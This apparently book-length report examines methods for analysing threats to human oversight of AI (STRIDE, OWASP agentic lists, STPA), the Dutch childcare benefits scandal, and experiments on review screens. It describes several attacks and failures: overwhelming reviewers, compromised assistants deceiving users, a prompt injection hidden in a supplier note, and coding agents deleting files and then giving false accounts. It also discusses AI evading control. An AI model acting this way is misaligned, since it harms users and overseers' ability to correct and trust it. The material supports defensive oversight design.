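Ditz and colleagues describe the threats they list as a starting point and their countermeasures as a minimal set. They expect real workplaces to have more assets, and warn that any added hardware or software could introduce new ways to attack. For systems already in operation, they recommend supplementing STRIDE with frameworks that follow the course of an attack, such as MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques.

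The paper's analysis is theoretical. It doesn't test any of the attacks on a working oversight process or estimate how likely or damaging each would be. The list therefore doesn't rank a bribed reviewer against a flood of network traffic, although one might be far more likely than the other in a particular office. The paper recommends that practitioners estimate how easy each threat is to carry out and how much damage it could do.

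The paper's denial-of-service threats all concern computers and networks. This is a more serious gap than missing numbers, because reviewers can run out of capacity too. At four minutes per flag, the benefits office can handle at most 360 flags a day if nobody takes a break. If a wave of fraudulent claims raised the number of flags from 320 to 480, the reviewers would have three minutes for each. The network could easily carry the 160 extra files, and there would be no obvious reason for a traffic filter to block them.

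STRIDE could have covered the threat of overloading reviewers with cases. The diagram already shows the reviewers as a process, and analysts routinely ask whether someone could overload a process. With too many cases, reviewers would not get to some files and would learn less about the rest. The omission therefore comes from how the checklist was applied, and another team could correct it without changing the method.

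Superiors have the highest privilege in the diagram, and their instructions go straight to the reviewers, but none of the listed threats comes from those instructions. An outsider who took over a superior's account could do more damage than one with a reviewer's login. The paper's training measures cover people who impersonate authority figures, which would help if a stranger posed as a superior by telephone, but much less if the message came from the superior's real account.

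A genuine manager can also disable oversight. Suppose the head of the benefits office tells the reviewers to confirm every flag until the backlog is gone. All logins are genuine, the data and the log are accurate, and the network is working, yet the reviewers confirm all 16 wrong flags each day. STRIDE is poorly suited to finding this failure because analysts use it to look for violations of a system's rules, and the manager has the authority to set those rules.

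An organisation that used the published list as a complete checklist could therefore end up with oversight that is secure but ineffective. The list is more useful if analysts also return to the diagram and ask what would happen if the information on each connection were false, late, excessive or improper. This would lead them to forged guidelines, floods of cases and harmful instructions, all of which travel along connections already shown there.

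### Overload and misplaced trust in OWASP's lists

OWASP's threat guide for AI agents fills part of this gap. It notes that methods such as STRIDE come from traditional computer security and that analysts have to expand them or map them to the weaknesses of AI. The guide takes the reader through six questions about an agent instead of following a single method. The questions include whether the agent relies on memory, uses tools or needs human engagement. The question about human engagement leads the analyst directly to the reviewers, whereas an analyst using STRIDE has to think of a person as something an attacker can overload.

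The guide's question about human engagement leads to two of its 17 numbered threats. In one, "Overwhelming Human in the Loop", an attacker exploits the limits of human attention with excessive requests, artificial time pressure or unnecessarily complex decisions, so that reviewers approve actions hastily and examine them less closely. In another version of this threat, the attacker tampers with the review interface by hiding important information or adding misleading context. The examples given by Ditz and colleagues do not include this kind of tampering.

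An attacker may also try to make reviewers trust an AI system too little. OWASP describes an attacker gradually introducing inconsistencies so that people become unsure which decisions are valid. In the benefits office, reviewers who distrusted the model might begin to reject correct flags. If they rejected one in ten of the 304 correct flags, about 30 improper payments a day would continue. The office would miss this damage if it measured only how many of the 16 wrong flags reviewers caught, and that figure might even improve.

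"Human Manipulation" exploits people's excessive trust in an AI system. In the guide's example, an attacker compromises a company's assistant so that it shows the wrong bank details for a supplier, and an employee trusts the assistant and transfers the money. The employee is a user who may have no formal duty of review, but is still the last person who could stop the payment. The employee has the power to stop it, acts freely and wants to pay the right supplier, and lacks only epistemic access, because the false details look genuine.

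*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), a shorter list announced in December 2025, also includes trust. It describes its ninth entry, "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation", as confident, polished explanations that mislead human operators into approving harmful actions. None of the ten titles mentions overloaded reviewers, so an organisation using only this list could easily overlook that problem.

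The short list reflects expert judgement, and OWASP (2025) reports that more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners contributed to it. Sotiropoulos and colleagues insist that its risks are not theoretical, and their announcement gives named examples for six of the ten entries but none for the exploitation of trust. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of people working with compromised AI agents, offers some direct evidence that such agents can deceive people. More than 90 per cent of the deceived participants reported being more cautious afterwards.

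To protect reviewers, OWASP recommends limiting notifications and approval requests, distributing work among reviewers, giving priority to risky cases and automating low-risk approvals. Automation saves time, but it means reviewers don't see some errors. If the benefits office automatically confirmed half of its 320 flags, reviewers could spend eight minutes on each of the others. But if 6 of the 16 wrong flags were in the automated half, reviewers could catch at most 10. An attacker who lowered a case's risk score could keep reviewers from seeing it.

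The guide also recommends AI-assisted summaries that explain a decision briefly and clearly to the reviewer. These could save time in an office where each file gets four minutes. They could also become the polished explanations that the Top 10 warns about, especially if the same compromised system writes both the decision and the summary. Ditz and colleagues expect that AI tools built to support reviewers may become targets. Reviewers therefore also need access to the original documents and enough time to consult them.

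OWASP classifies overload as an attack but traces the weakness to systems that grow beyond what people can supervise, which can happen without an attacker. If the agency extended its model to another benefit and genuine claims raised the number of flags from 320 to 480 a day, the reviewers would again have three minutes for each file.

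## How can oversight fail when nobody attacks it?

In the benefits office, a flood of genuine claims or a manager's order to confirm every flag can defeat oversight without any attacker. Safety engineers look for such failures with Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that Nancy Leveson and John Thomas of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed. Leveson and Thomas treat safety as a control problem, in which somebody or something has to keep a system within safe limits. The analyst looks for ways that control could be absent, wrong or late. The method suits human oversight because a reviewer's job is to control what an AI system does.

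### Accidents in which nothing breaks

In older methods of hazard analysis, analysts divide a system into components, work out how each might fail and combine the results. Leveson and Thomas (2018) point out in the *STPA Handbook* that this works only if the components act independently and behave the same way in the whole system as they do alone. These conditions often don't hold in systems that combine a lot of software with people.

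One example comes from the car ferries of Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The motion of the ferries set off the devices, so the cars could not drive off in port, and the ferry system stopped until tow trucks arrived. No part of the cars had failed, and the device had worked as its designers intended.

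Pilots at the University of Graz kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. When a real aircraft brakes to a halt, its nose dips slightly. The simulator's software left out that movement, so the pilots braked longer and harder than necessary. The best solution was to restore the missing cue, rather than blame the pilots, retrain them or buy stronger pedals. An organisation that disciplines reviewers for missed errors may be making a similar mistake if their work gives them no sign when they miss one.

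### Naming the losses and drawing the loop

STPA has four steps. The analyst begins by listing the losses, which are outcomes that people with a stake in the system would find unacceptable. The benefits office might list two losses, an entitled household going without its money and public money going to someone who isn't entitled to it.

The analyst then names the hazards, such as a stop order against an entitled household. A tired reviewer is a possible cause of this hazard, so the analyst considers it later. Leveson and Thomas warn that naming causes too early makes it easy to overlook less obvious ones.

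Inverting a hazard gives the constraint that no stop order may remain in force against an entitled household. If that constraint fails, a second one requires the office to find and lift the order before the next payment date. Writing down the second constraint exposes a gap, because nobody in the office looks for wrong flags after a reviewer has confirmed them.

In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure. A controller, which can be a person, an organisation or a machine, sends control actions down to whatever it controls and receives feedback from below. It chooses those actions using a decision rule and its picture of what it controls, which engineers call a process model or, in people, a mental model. Height on the page represents authority. A downward arrow means only that a controller can send an instruction, not that anyone will obey it.

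In the benefits office, the managers at the top set the reviewers' targets, working hours and rules of evidence. The model flags claims, the reviewers confirm or reject each flag, and the payment system stops payment on claims whose flags are confirmed. Feedback travels up from the claimants at the bottom, who complain, appeal and send in missing documents. The model gives the reviewers a reason with each flag, and the reviewers send daily totals to the managers.

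Drawing the loop can reveal a flaw before any further analysis. Leveson and Thomas mention controllers who lack the feedback they need, feedback that goes to people who cannot act on it, and two controllers who can send conflicting commands to the same component. The benefits office could easily have all three. A separate legal unit might handle appeals and never tell the reviewers which of their decisions it overturned. The telephone staff might hear complaints but be unable to restart a payment. The model might check every claim again in a nightly batch run and flag one that a reviewer cleared the day before.

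### Four ways a rejection can go wrong

The third step is to look for unsafe control actions, which are interventions that lead to a hazard in a particular context. Analysts consider four types for every control action. For "reject this flag", the results might look like this:

| Type of unsafe control action | In the benefits office | Resulting hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | A reviewer does not reject a flag although the claimant is entitled to the money | A stop order stands against an entitled household |
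| Given when it causes a hazard | A reviewer rejects a correct flag | The office keeps paying a claim it should stop |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | A reviewer rejects a wrong flag after the payment has stopped | A stop order stands against an entitled household |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The next batch run undoes a correct rejection | A stop order may again stand against an entitled household |

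The context has to state what is actually true, as in "The reviewer does not reject the flag when the claimant is entitled." Replacing "when the claimant is entitled" with "when she believes the model has checked the file" would be wrong, because it puts a cause where the context should be and makes the analyst less likely to look for other causes.

A reviewer can reject a flag too late even in an office where payments stop only after confirmation. This can happen if the office treats flags still unanswered at closing time as confirmed. If a reviewer opens the file the next morning and correctly rejects the flag, the payment has already stopped, and it stays stopped unless a rejection also restarts payments.

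Strictly, the fourth type applies only to actions that last for some time, such as keeping the brakes on. If a rejection is a single click with no duration, the analyst would deal with the batch run in the next step, which covers correct actions that don't take proper effect. If the office treats a rejection as a standing instruction to keep paying, the batch run ends that instruction too soon. The analysis should uncover the problem either way.

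Leveson and Thomas say that these four types provably cover every kind of unsafe action, but an analyst may still miss some of the contexts in which one could occur. They also advise keeping an unsafe action on the list even if a safeguard exists, because STPA deliberately considers the worst case. For example, an appeal might restore a payment that the office wrongly stopped, but some claimants won't appeal.

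### Tracing the causes

In the last step, the analyst works backwards from each unsafe action to the scenarios that could produce it. A controller may act unsafely because it breaks down, follows a poor decision rule, receives an unsafe instruction from another controller or has a mistaken picture of what it controls. The analyst also looks for scenarios in which the controller acts correctly but its action has no effect.

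A reviewer may fail to reject a wrong flag because she misunderstands the model. For example, a claimant has sent in a document that proves her entitlement, but the model reads only documents that the office had processed by the previous night. The reviewer thinks the model's information is up to date, so she confirms the flag without looking for newer evidence. The analyst has to find out why this misunderstanding persists. In this case, the legal unit later overturns the decision but doesn't tell the reviewer. She could confirm five or six wrong flags a day for months without any sign that she has misunderstood the model.

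Conflicting instructions could lead to the same unsafe action. Under the office's guidelines, reviewers may have to reject a flag whenever the evidence is doubtful, while their manager tells them to clear the queue every day and to reject only with written proof. A doubtful file takes longer than four minutes to review. The manager sees the queue every evening but never the wrong confirmations, so a reviewer who wants to avoid trouble will probably follow the manager. Training reviewers to recognise doubtful evidence would not remove this conflict.

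The batch run needs a different explanation. Suppose the office stores rejections in the review software, but the model reads only the claims database, so each night it finds the same facts and flags the same claim again. The reviewer thinks she has settled the case, and whoever gets it next sees no record of her decision.

The effect can be large. Suppose the reviewers catch 12 of the 16 wrong flags on the first day, and all 12 come back the next day along with 16 new ones. If the reviewers keep catching three-quarters of the wrong flags, the returning flags rise towards 48 a day. By the eighth working day, checking them takes more than the 160 minutes the reviewers have to spare. Even if the office found the extra time, the number of entitled households losing their payments would rise from 4 a day towards 16, the same as with no review. An office that measured only the daily catch rate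 would miss this rise, because the rate would stay at 75 per cent. This assumes that reviewers judge each returning file afresh, so a reviewer who recognised old cases would do better.

Beginners can find this step difficult. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, presents a formal procedure for people who get stuck and for checking a set of scenarios for gaps. The procedure sorts scenarios by where control breaks down. The controller may act wrongly despite correct feedback, or act wrongly because the feedback is bad. A correct action may also fail to reach the process, or reach it without producing the expected response. In the benefits office, the missing appeal results are a feedback problem. The batch run is a response problem, because the rejection reaches the system but doesn't keep the claim cleared.

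### What researchers found when they applied STPA to AI

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to three AI systems. One estimates the risk of sepsis in premature babies in the Netherlands, another adjusts insulin doses for people with diabetes in Canada, and the third generates images for artists who plan videos. The lead author gathered different amounts of information for each. She had a preliminary meeting with the developers and a published paper for the sepsis system, eight months of regular meetings with two researchers for the insulin system, and eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants for the image system.

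The team drew nine control diagrams, three per system, and found that the basic steps of STPA carried over to AI. Deciding who controls whom was harder. A doctor who may ignore a sepsis alert controls how the system is used. But if the hospital requires doctors to act on every alert, the system in effect controls the doctor, even though it is officially a decision-support tool. A similar reversal could occur in the benefits office if reviewers had to justify every rejection in writing but could confirm flags with one click.

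Recurring causes included missing feedback between teams and users' mistaken mental models. For example, a doctor who misunderstands why an alert has sounded might order the wrong test, even if an audit of the model alone found its accuracy acceptable. Another cause Rismani and colleagues identified is that retraining, updates or wider use can change what an AI system does faster than the organisation changes its safeguards. Analysts using STPA do not usually consider this cause, because they have mostly applied the method to systems with fixed capabilities.

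The researchers turned their experience into a guideline called PHASE. They compared the hazards with the literature, consulted experts on the systems and tried the guideline with graduate students. These checks suggest that the hazards are plausible and that people can follow the instructions, but they don't show how many hazards the analysis missed or whether using the guideline prevents harm. The researchers also note that the results depend on the analysts' values and assumptions, and suggest that several people analyse the same system and compare their lists.

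Later work has concentrated on loss of control, which ranges from a temporary failure to stop an AI system to a permanent loss of human authority. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides a table of prompts for the last two steps of STPA. The prompts help analysts consider causes specific to AI, such as a system that processes information much faster than the person in charge, or one that obeys instructions only when they don't interfere with its own goals. According to the paper, interventions that are mistimed or last the wrong length of time are likely to be especially hard to prevent because of the difference in speed.

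Their table covers a simple loop in which people control a process that contains an AI system. It largely leaves out the management and regulation above that loop, and people who deliberately undermine control. In the benefits office, the prompts would help an analyst worried that the model works too fast for the reviewers, but would help little with a manager's instruction to confirm everything. Barrett and colleagues demonstrate the table on an invented intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They did not compare their framework with others, and they say no hazard analysis is guaranteed to find every route to loss of control.

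Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, examined an AI agent that writes code inside the company that developed it. Sean Fillingham worked on both papers, so the second isn't an independent test of the first. The researchers used public documents to model a generic company in which a safety team, a software engineer and the agent control the company's code.

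They named six losses and eight hazards. One hazard is that the safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy. The corresponding constraint requires safeguards and oversight to match or exceed the model's capabilities and autonomy at all times. If they fall behind, the company must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to work the existing ones can cover. Another constraint requires oversight to detect and stop any safety-relevant action faster than the system can carry it out. If oversight is too slow to do this, the company must slow the system down or hold back its outputs.

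The same rule would make sense in the benefits office. If the supplier updated the model to flag a new kind of claim, the reviewers would need to learn how those flags go wrong before receiving any, or the office would have to leave the new function off. The constraint doesn't include a way to measure whether oversight matches capability, so the office would have to set its own test, such as a minimum catch rate on the new flags.

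Carlucci and colleagues derived 22 unsafe control actions from seven control actions. In one of them, the safety team shuts down the agent only after it has produced harmful outputs. This might happen because the warning was stuck in a queue, or because the team understood the danger but had to wait for approval. A language model drafted about 250 scenarios, and another instance of the model grouped them into patterns. The paper's text puts the number of patterns at approximately 30, although its table lists 35. The patterns include excessive trust in the system, warnings lost among routine data, and controllers who each assume that someone else will act.

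The team reports that the 250 scenarios were independently verified, but this check can only show that a scenario makes sense, not that it happens. The team had no operational data from a company to confirm its findings, so it did not rank the scenarios by likelihood or severity. It describes the patterns as candidates and acknowledges that other analysts might have drawn a different control structure. None of the three research teams counted how many real failures its analysis had predicted.

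Carlucci and colleagues also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to study how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to a hazard even if the controls operate as designed. They found that a company might grant a few more exceptions, remove alerts that never seem to find anything and leave its review rules unchanged as the volume of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but they all weaken oversight. An analyst who uses STPA to examine one control action at a time could miss this gradual decline.

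### STPA and STRIDE on the same process

Analysts using STRIDE start from possible attacks, whereas those using STPA start from losses and look for interventions that could fail to prevent them. Neither Ditz and colleagues nor the STPA studies above applied both to the same oversight process, so comparing the methods requires reasoning from an example.

| Threat in the benefits office | STRIDE | STPA |
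|---|---|---|
| An intruder uses a reviewer's login | Finds it under spoofing | Finds it if the analyst asks what an adversary could do |
| An outsider copies claim files | Finds it under information disclosure | Misses it unless the list of losses includes private data |
| A manager orders reviewers to confirm every flag | Probably misses it, because the manager has the authority | Finds it as an unsafe instruction from a higher controller |
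| The batch run undoes rejections | Probably misses it, because no one breaks a rule | Finds it as a correct action that doesn't last |
| Genuine claims exceed the reviewers' capacity | Finds it only if the analyst applies denial of service to people | Finds it as a missing or late rejection |
| The legal unit keeps appeal results to itself | Misses it | Finds it as missing feedback |

STPA does better on the last four threats, but the example partly favours it because the office's worst problems concern who can correct whom. An agency whose main worry was the theft of medical records would get more from STRIDE. Rismani and colleagues also point out that STPA leaves little room for collaboration or social influence because it describes every relationship as control and feedback. If the three reviewers discussed difficult files over lunch and gradually adopted the most confident colleague's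 view, the diagram might have no arrow to show that influence.

STRIDE probably takes less work for a first pass. The diagram by Ditz and colleagues has six connections, which with six categories of attack give at most 36 combinations, and the analyst can dismiss many of them quickly. Carlucci and colleagues had about eleven scenarios for each unsafe control action. At that rate, the benefits office would have about 45 scenarios for the four unsafe versions of "reject this flag" alone, before the analyst had examined any instructions from the managers. Grouping similar scenarios would shorten the list, but someone would still have to decide which ones belonged together.

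STPA also takes more training than a checklist. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, says that people need practice with a qualified instructor to become proficient. Leveson and Thomas report that STPA found everything that traditional hazard analyses found, and more, at much lower cost. However, they developed the method, and they do not name STRIDE among the methods they compared it with.

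A small office could limit the work by applying STPA only to the few actions that decide whether a household gets its money: confirming a flag, rejecting it and setting the reviewers' targets. It could then use STRIDE on the connections that carry those actions and the feedback about them. This order would help the office focus its security work on connections where interference could cause one of the losses it has named.

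### When another method fits better

STPA-Sec extends STPA to deliberate attacks and suits a team that has already drawn a control structure and wants to cover accidents and attackers in one analysis. In the simple version in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, the team asks how an adversary could forge, alter, block or read the feedback or the command in each scenario. Failure mode and effects analysis lists the ways each component could fail and what would follow. It suits servers, network links and other parts that break in known ways, but, as Carlucci and colleagues note, it is less suited to hazards that arise from interactions between working parts. An attack tree puts one attacker's goal at the top and branches into the ways of reaching it. The benefits office could use one to compare the ways someone might stop a particular person's payment and see which safeguard would block the most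 branches. An attack tree would not help with the nightly batch run, because there is no attacker whose goal could go at the top.

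## When does the screen keep reviewers from seeing what they approve?

Hazard analyses often trace an unsafe decision to a mistaken belief about what the AI system is doing. Reviewers base most of their beliefs about the system on what a screen shows them, so a badly designed screen can cause oversight to fail even when reviewers are competent, rested and willing to object.

A screen may leave out the reasons or evidence behind an output. It may show a technical command but not its consequence, or one step when the harm lies in a sequence of steps. All of these faults remove epistemic access, because the reviewer lacks a fact the decision depends on. A screen can also make approval easier than refusal. This mainly undermines self-control, since a reviewer may suspect that an output is wrong and still approve it.

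### Files without reasons: the Dutch childcare benefits case

From April 2013 to November 2019, the benefits department of the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose which applications for childcare and rent benefits its staff should check by hand. Each month the model scored every draft decision from 0 to 1, with a higher score meaning a greater risk of error. The score came from several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare provider. Until October 2018, one indicator for childcare benefit was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and applicants without it scored higher.

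The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, reported in July 2020 that when the model selected an application, staff could look at the data the applicant had entered and the applicant's nationality, but could not see which indicators had produced the score. The Dutch finance ministry, Ministerie van Financiën (2021), confirmed in a letter to parliament that staff knew neither the reason for the selection nor the score, and that they checked the application against the legal requirements. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) also reports that officials received no reason for a high score, but it cites the data protection authority for this, so the ministry's letter is the stronger confirmation.

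If staff found something wrong, they asked the family for documents. According to the ministry, families' benefits were wrongly changed when documents did not arrive or when the department failed to record them properly. Amnesty International adds that parents who asked which information was wrong or missing often got no answer. The two accounts differ on how selection affected a family's income. Amnesty International writes that payments stopped immediately. The ministry says that new applicants sometimes waited several months, while families already receiving the benefit kept the original amount and waited only for an increase they had requested.

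Even with the risk score hidden, the Dutch staff knew that the system had picked out the file, which was itself a sign of suspicion. Without the indicators, they couldn't direct their check at the likely error. They also couldn't tell from their screens that a lack of Dutch citizenship was raising scores, so they could hardly object to it. The argument for hiding a score is that a reviewer who doesn't know the model gave a file 0.95 can't simply defer to the number and has to judge the file on its merits.

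The department later used the results of these manual checks as new training examples. A family that wrongly lost money because of a mislaid document could have become an example of an incorrect application, and similar families would then have scored higher. The screen showed no reasons, so nobody checking a file could connect the outcome with the indicator behind it, which made such a mistake harder to find.

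The screen explains only part of the scandal, which harmed tens of thousands of parents and children and led the Dutch government to resign in January 2021. Under the law, small mistakes led to large repayments, and the ministry acknowledged that officials applied it strictly. Better-informed reviewers would still have had to apply it. In 2021, the ministry piloted a successor model on 500 applications for rent benefit. Unlike in the earlier system, reviewers knew why the model had selected an application, and they told the applicant the reason. The ministry was still evaluating the pilot when it wrote to parliament in November 2021.

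### Do explanations help reviewers or persuade them?

Adding the model's reasons to the screen can show a reviewer where to look for an error, but it can also make a wrong output sound convincing. Recent experiments have found both effects, and the results depend heavily on what else the screen contains.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports the clearest benefit from explanations. People answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with advice from an AI system. When they saw only the system's answer, they agreed with it in 62.5 per cent of cases where it was right and recovered from its mistake in 27.5 per cent of cases where it was wrong. When they also saw an explanation written by a language model, agreement with right answers rose to 89.2 per cent and recovery from wrong ones to 47.5 per cent. The explanations therefore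 did more than increase trust, which on its own should have made recovery from wrong answers less frequent.

Even in that group, participants left more than half of the system's mistakes uncorrected. The task probably also favoured explanations. An LSAT question usually contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an argument against the text. A reviewer in the benefits office who reads that a claimant's income was too high in March can't check that without the payslip.

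*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested showing people a model's evidence without its conclusion. Participants checked factual claims on which the model had low confidence. When the model's judgement was right, showing only the evidence it had found, next to search results, raised their accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent. When the model was wrong, accuracy was 64.0 per cent with the evidence and 61.5 per cent without it, which is no meaningful difference. No other display improved accuracy in the first case without reducing it in the second, because the others led people to rely on the model too much.

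*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that source passages and explanations from a language model both let people check AI answers faster without lowering their overall accuracy. But the explanations also recommended a decision, and people missed errors when they relied on the explanations inappropriately. The paper draws on older automation research, which distinguishes machines that gather information for a person from machines that also decide. When the machine also decides, the person finds it harder to notice a mistake or recover from it.

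Seeing a model's answer can mislead people even when the model is known to be unsure. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) used 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. The model got 76 of them wrong. People who saw its answers did much better on the questions it got right, but no better on the ones it got wrong, where they adopted its answer more than half the time. This pattern did not appear when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers.

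Not every experiment finds that explanations change reliance. *Show me the evidence* (2026) tested AI-supported fact-checking with explanations that picked out relevant parts of the evidence and showed how they led to the system's verdict or its level of certainty. People who read these explanations followed wrong advice about as often as people who got none, yet they rated the explanations as more helpful than no explanation. An organisation that surveyed its reviewers about a new screen could therefore get enthusiastic answers while the number of missed errors stayed the same. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) appears to report the same experiment, so the two papers count as one result.

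Reviewers who rely too much on an AI system can still do better than they would without it. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) examined reviews of court judgments against defendants who had not responded. Unaided people did worse than the AI assistant on every legal requirement. With its help, they accepted some of its mistakes but caught most, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost from the mistakes they accepted.

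The benefits office would need to know more than that balance. If a new explanation led reviewers to confirm ten more correct flags a day but also to approve four more wrong ones, they would make a net six more correct decisions, but four more entitled households would lose their payments. The office should therefore test an explanation separately on right and wrong flags, as most of these experiments did.

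On the present evidence, the safest screen shows the source material before any verdict and links each reason to the document behind it. The choice of source material also matters, because *Show me the evidence* warns that selective evidence could be highly persuasive. In the benefits office, a screen that showed only "the model's evidence" would leave out any document that arrived too late for the model to read. So the reviewer needs the current claim file, with the model's reasons marked on it.

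### Commands without consequences

Reviewers must often judge an AI agent's action before it happens. Many coding agents, which write and run software on a person's computer, display a command and request permission before running it. The person may approve the command without being able to tell what it will do to their files.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from issue trackers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and the US National Vulnerability Database. The collection excludes duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 described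 a weakness without demonstrated impact.

The researchers labelled the first 100 reports by hand. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers checked its work and refined the definitions. User review was a contributing cause in 105 reports. In 80 of these, users had let actions go ahead automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative, so at least six involved both problems. Faults in the model were a contributing cause in 168 reports, and faults in the software that runs its commands in 218. Some reports had more than one of these causes.

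Reviewers may learn little about an action from the command they are asked to approve. In one example from the paper, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file. The approval request displayed a short program that checked whether the file existed, made the change and searched for the result. Only someone who could read the program would have known that it just changed one word. A short command can be just as obscure. Permission to run a setup script covers everything in the script, but the prompt shows none of its contents.

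The study is useful evidence of the kinds of failure that occur, but its counts don't show how often approval prompts fail. People are more likely to report a wiped drive than a harmful command that somebody refused, and nobody knows how many approvals went well. The study also suggests that clearer prompts alone would have a limited effect, since in most of the 105 reports the trouble was that the user had stopped reviewing individual actions.

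Asking the agent to describe the consequence in plain language would not be reliable. Among reports that recorded how the agent reacted to the harm, it carried on as though nothing had gone wrong in 68 per cent and gave a false account in another 11 per cent. More generally, the text a person approves can differ from the action the system then carries out.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design principle that addresses both problems, which is to build the display from a separate monitor's record of the action and never from the agent's own description. The system should also check again if any detail changes after the review. In the benefits office, the screen would then show the exact order waiting for the payment system, such as "stop all payments to this household from 1 March", even if the agent's summary called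 it a temporary check.

Zhong and colleagues apply a similar idea to files. Their system, YoloFS, lets an agent work but holds back its changes until the user has seen which files it would alter, delete or rename. The user can then judge the actual effect of a command instead of having to predict it. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as before and needed fewer interactions with the user. Holding back changes works only when they can be undone. Reading a password can't be undone, so YoloFS still has to ask the user before an agent opens sensitive files.

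### Harm spread over several steps

An accurate description of a single action may not give the reviewer enough information to judge it. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor only the summary totals. A hostile instruction hidden in a supplier's note causes the agent to copy the detailed invoices into a report. The agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the reviewer has no reason to refuse unless the screen also shows where the contents came from.

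The same thing could happen in the benefits office without an attacker. Suppose the agency lets an AI agent collect evidence for its reviewers. The agent misreads a form and changes a claimant's postal address. It sends a request for proof of rent to the new address, waits two weeks and proposes to stop the payment because nobody has replied. If the screen shows only the last step, the proposal appears to follow the rules. To catch the mistake, the reviewer would need to see that the agent had changed the address the day before it sent the letter.

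Hossain and colleagues tested whether a different display helps people catch such cases. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each participant decided on 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. The first interface showed a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but linked the relevant events and stated their combined consequence in one place. It did not tell participants whether the action broke the user's instruction.

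| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 0.210 |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 0.187 |
| User's instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 0.164 |
| Same facts, arranged by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 0.143 |

The Brier score measures how well people's confidence matched their results, and lower is better. A person who said they were 50 per cent sure every time would score 0.25, so participants with only a short description had little idea when they were right. Those who saw the consequence were more accurate and better at judging their own accuracy.

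Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points when reviewers saw the full log instead of the short description, and by a further 8.3 points when the display arranged those facts by consequence. The second reduction is much less certain. After adjustment for differences between participants and scenarios, the estimated reduction was 7.9 points, but the plausible range ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so the arrangement may have had no effect on unsafe approvals. It did save about five seconds per decision compared with the log.

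The consequence display also did not help in the hardest cases, where a violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the log and the same number with the display. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single sentence may be too short to convey such a chain, and that reviewers may need a small diagram or a step-by-step account.

The sample is another reason for caution. The volunteers, recruited through social media, did not risk losing their jobs over a bad decision. They made 12 decisions in about 20 minutes, whereas each reviewer in the benefits office makes about 107 a day. It is unclear whether the volunteers were more or less careful than professionals. Half of their requests were unsafe, which would keep most people alert, and the researchers expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare. The researchers also did not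 register their analysis in advance.

The small fall in legitimate approvals would also matter more outside the experiment. If 10 of every 1,000 requests were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the study, replacing the short description with the consequence display would prevent about three unsafe approvals and lead people to refuse about 58 more legitimate requests. That could be worthwhile if an unsafe request exposes medical records and a refusal wastes a minute, but not if each refusal delays somebody's rent.

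Finally, the volunteers saw only correct statements about consequences. In a separate test without participants, the monitor that would have to produce those statements raised an alert at 107 of 120 points where an agent was about to break the user's instruction, missed seven, and reported that it lacked evidence for the other six. A reviewer would see nothing unusual in the missed cases, and might trust the screen more because it was usually right. Hossain and colleagues call for a further study with deliberately wrong summaries. Until someone runs that study, a consequence statement should link to the events behind it and show any gaps in the record.

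### When approval is easier than refusal

A reviewer can have all the necessary facts and still find that one decision takes much more work than the other. In the benefits office, confirming a flag might take one click, while rejecting it opens a form that takes ten minutes. If the reviewers rejected all 16 wrong flags, the forms would take all 160 minutes they have to spare each day. A reviewer who was behind by the afternoon would have an incentive to believe the model's flag was right.

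If the office leaves the reviewer no time to complete the form, it removes her causal power as well as her self-control, and the "reject" button becomes a pseudo-option. An organisation that tests only whether reviewers understand what they see will miss this fault, because the information on the screen may still be perfect.

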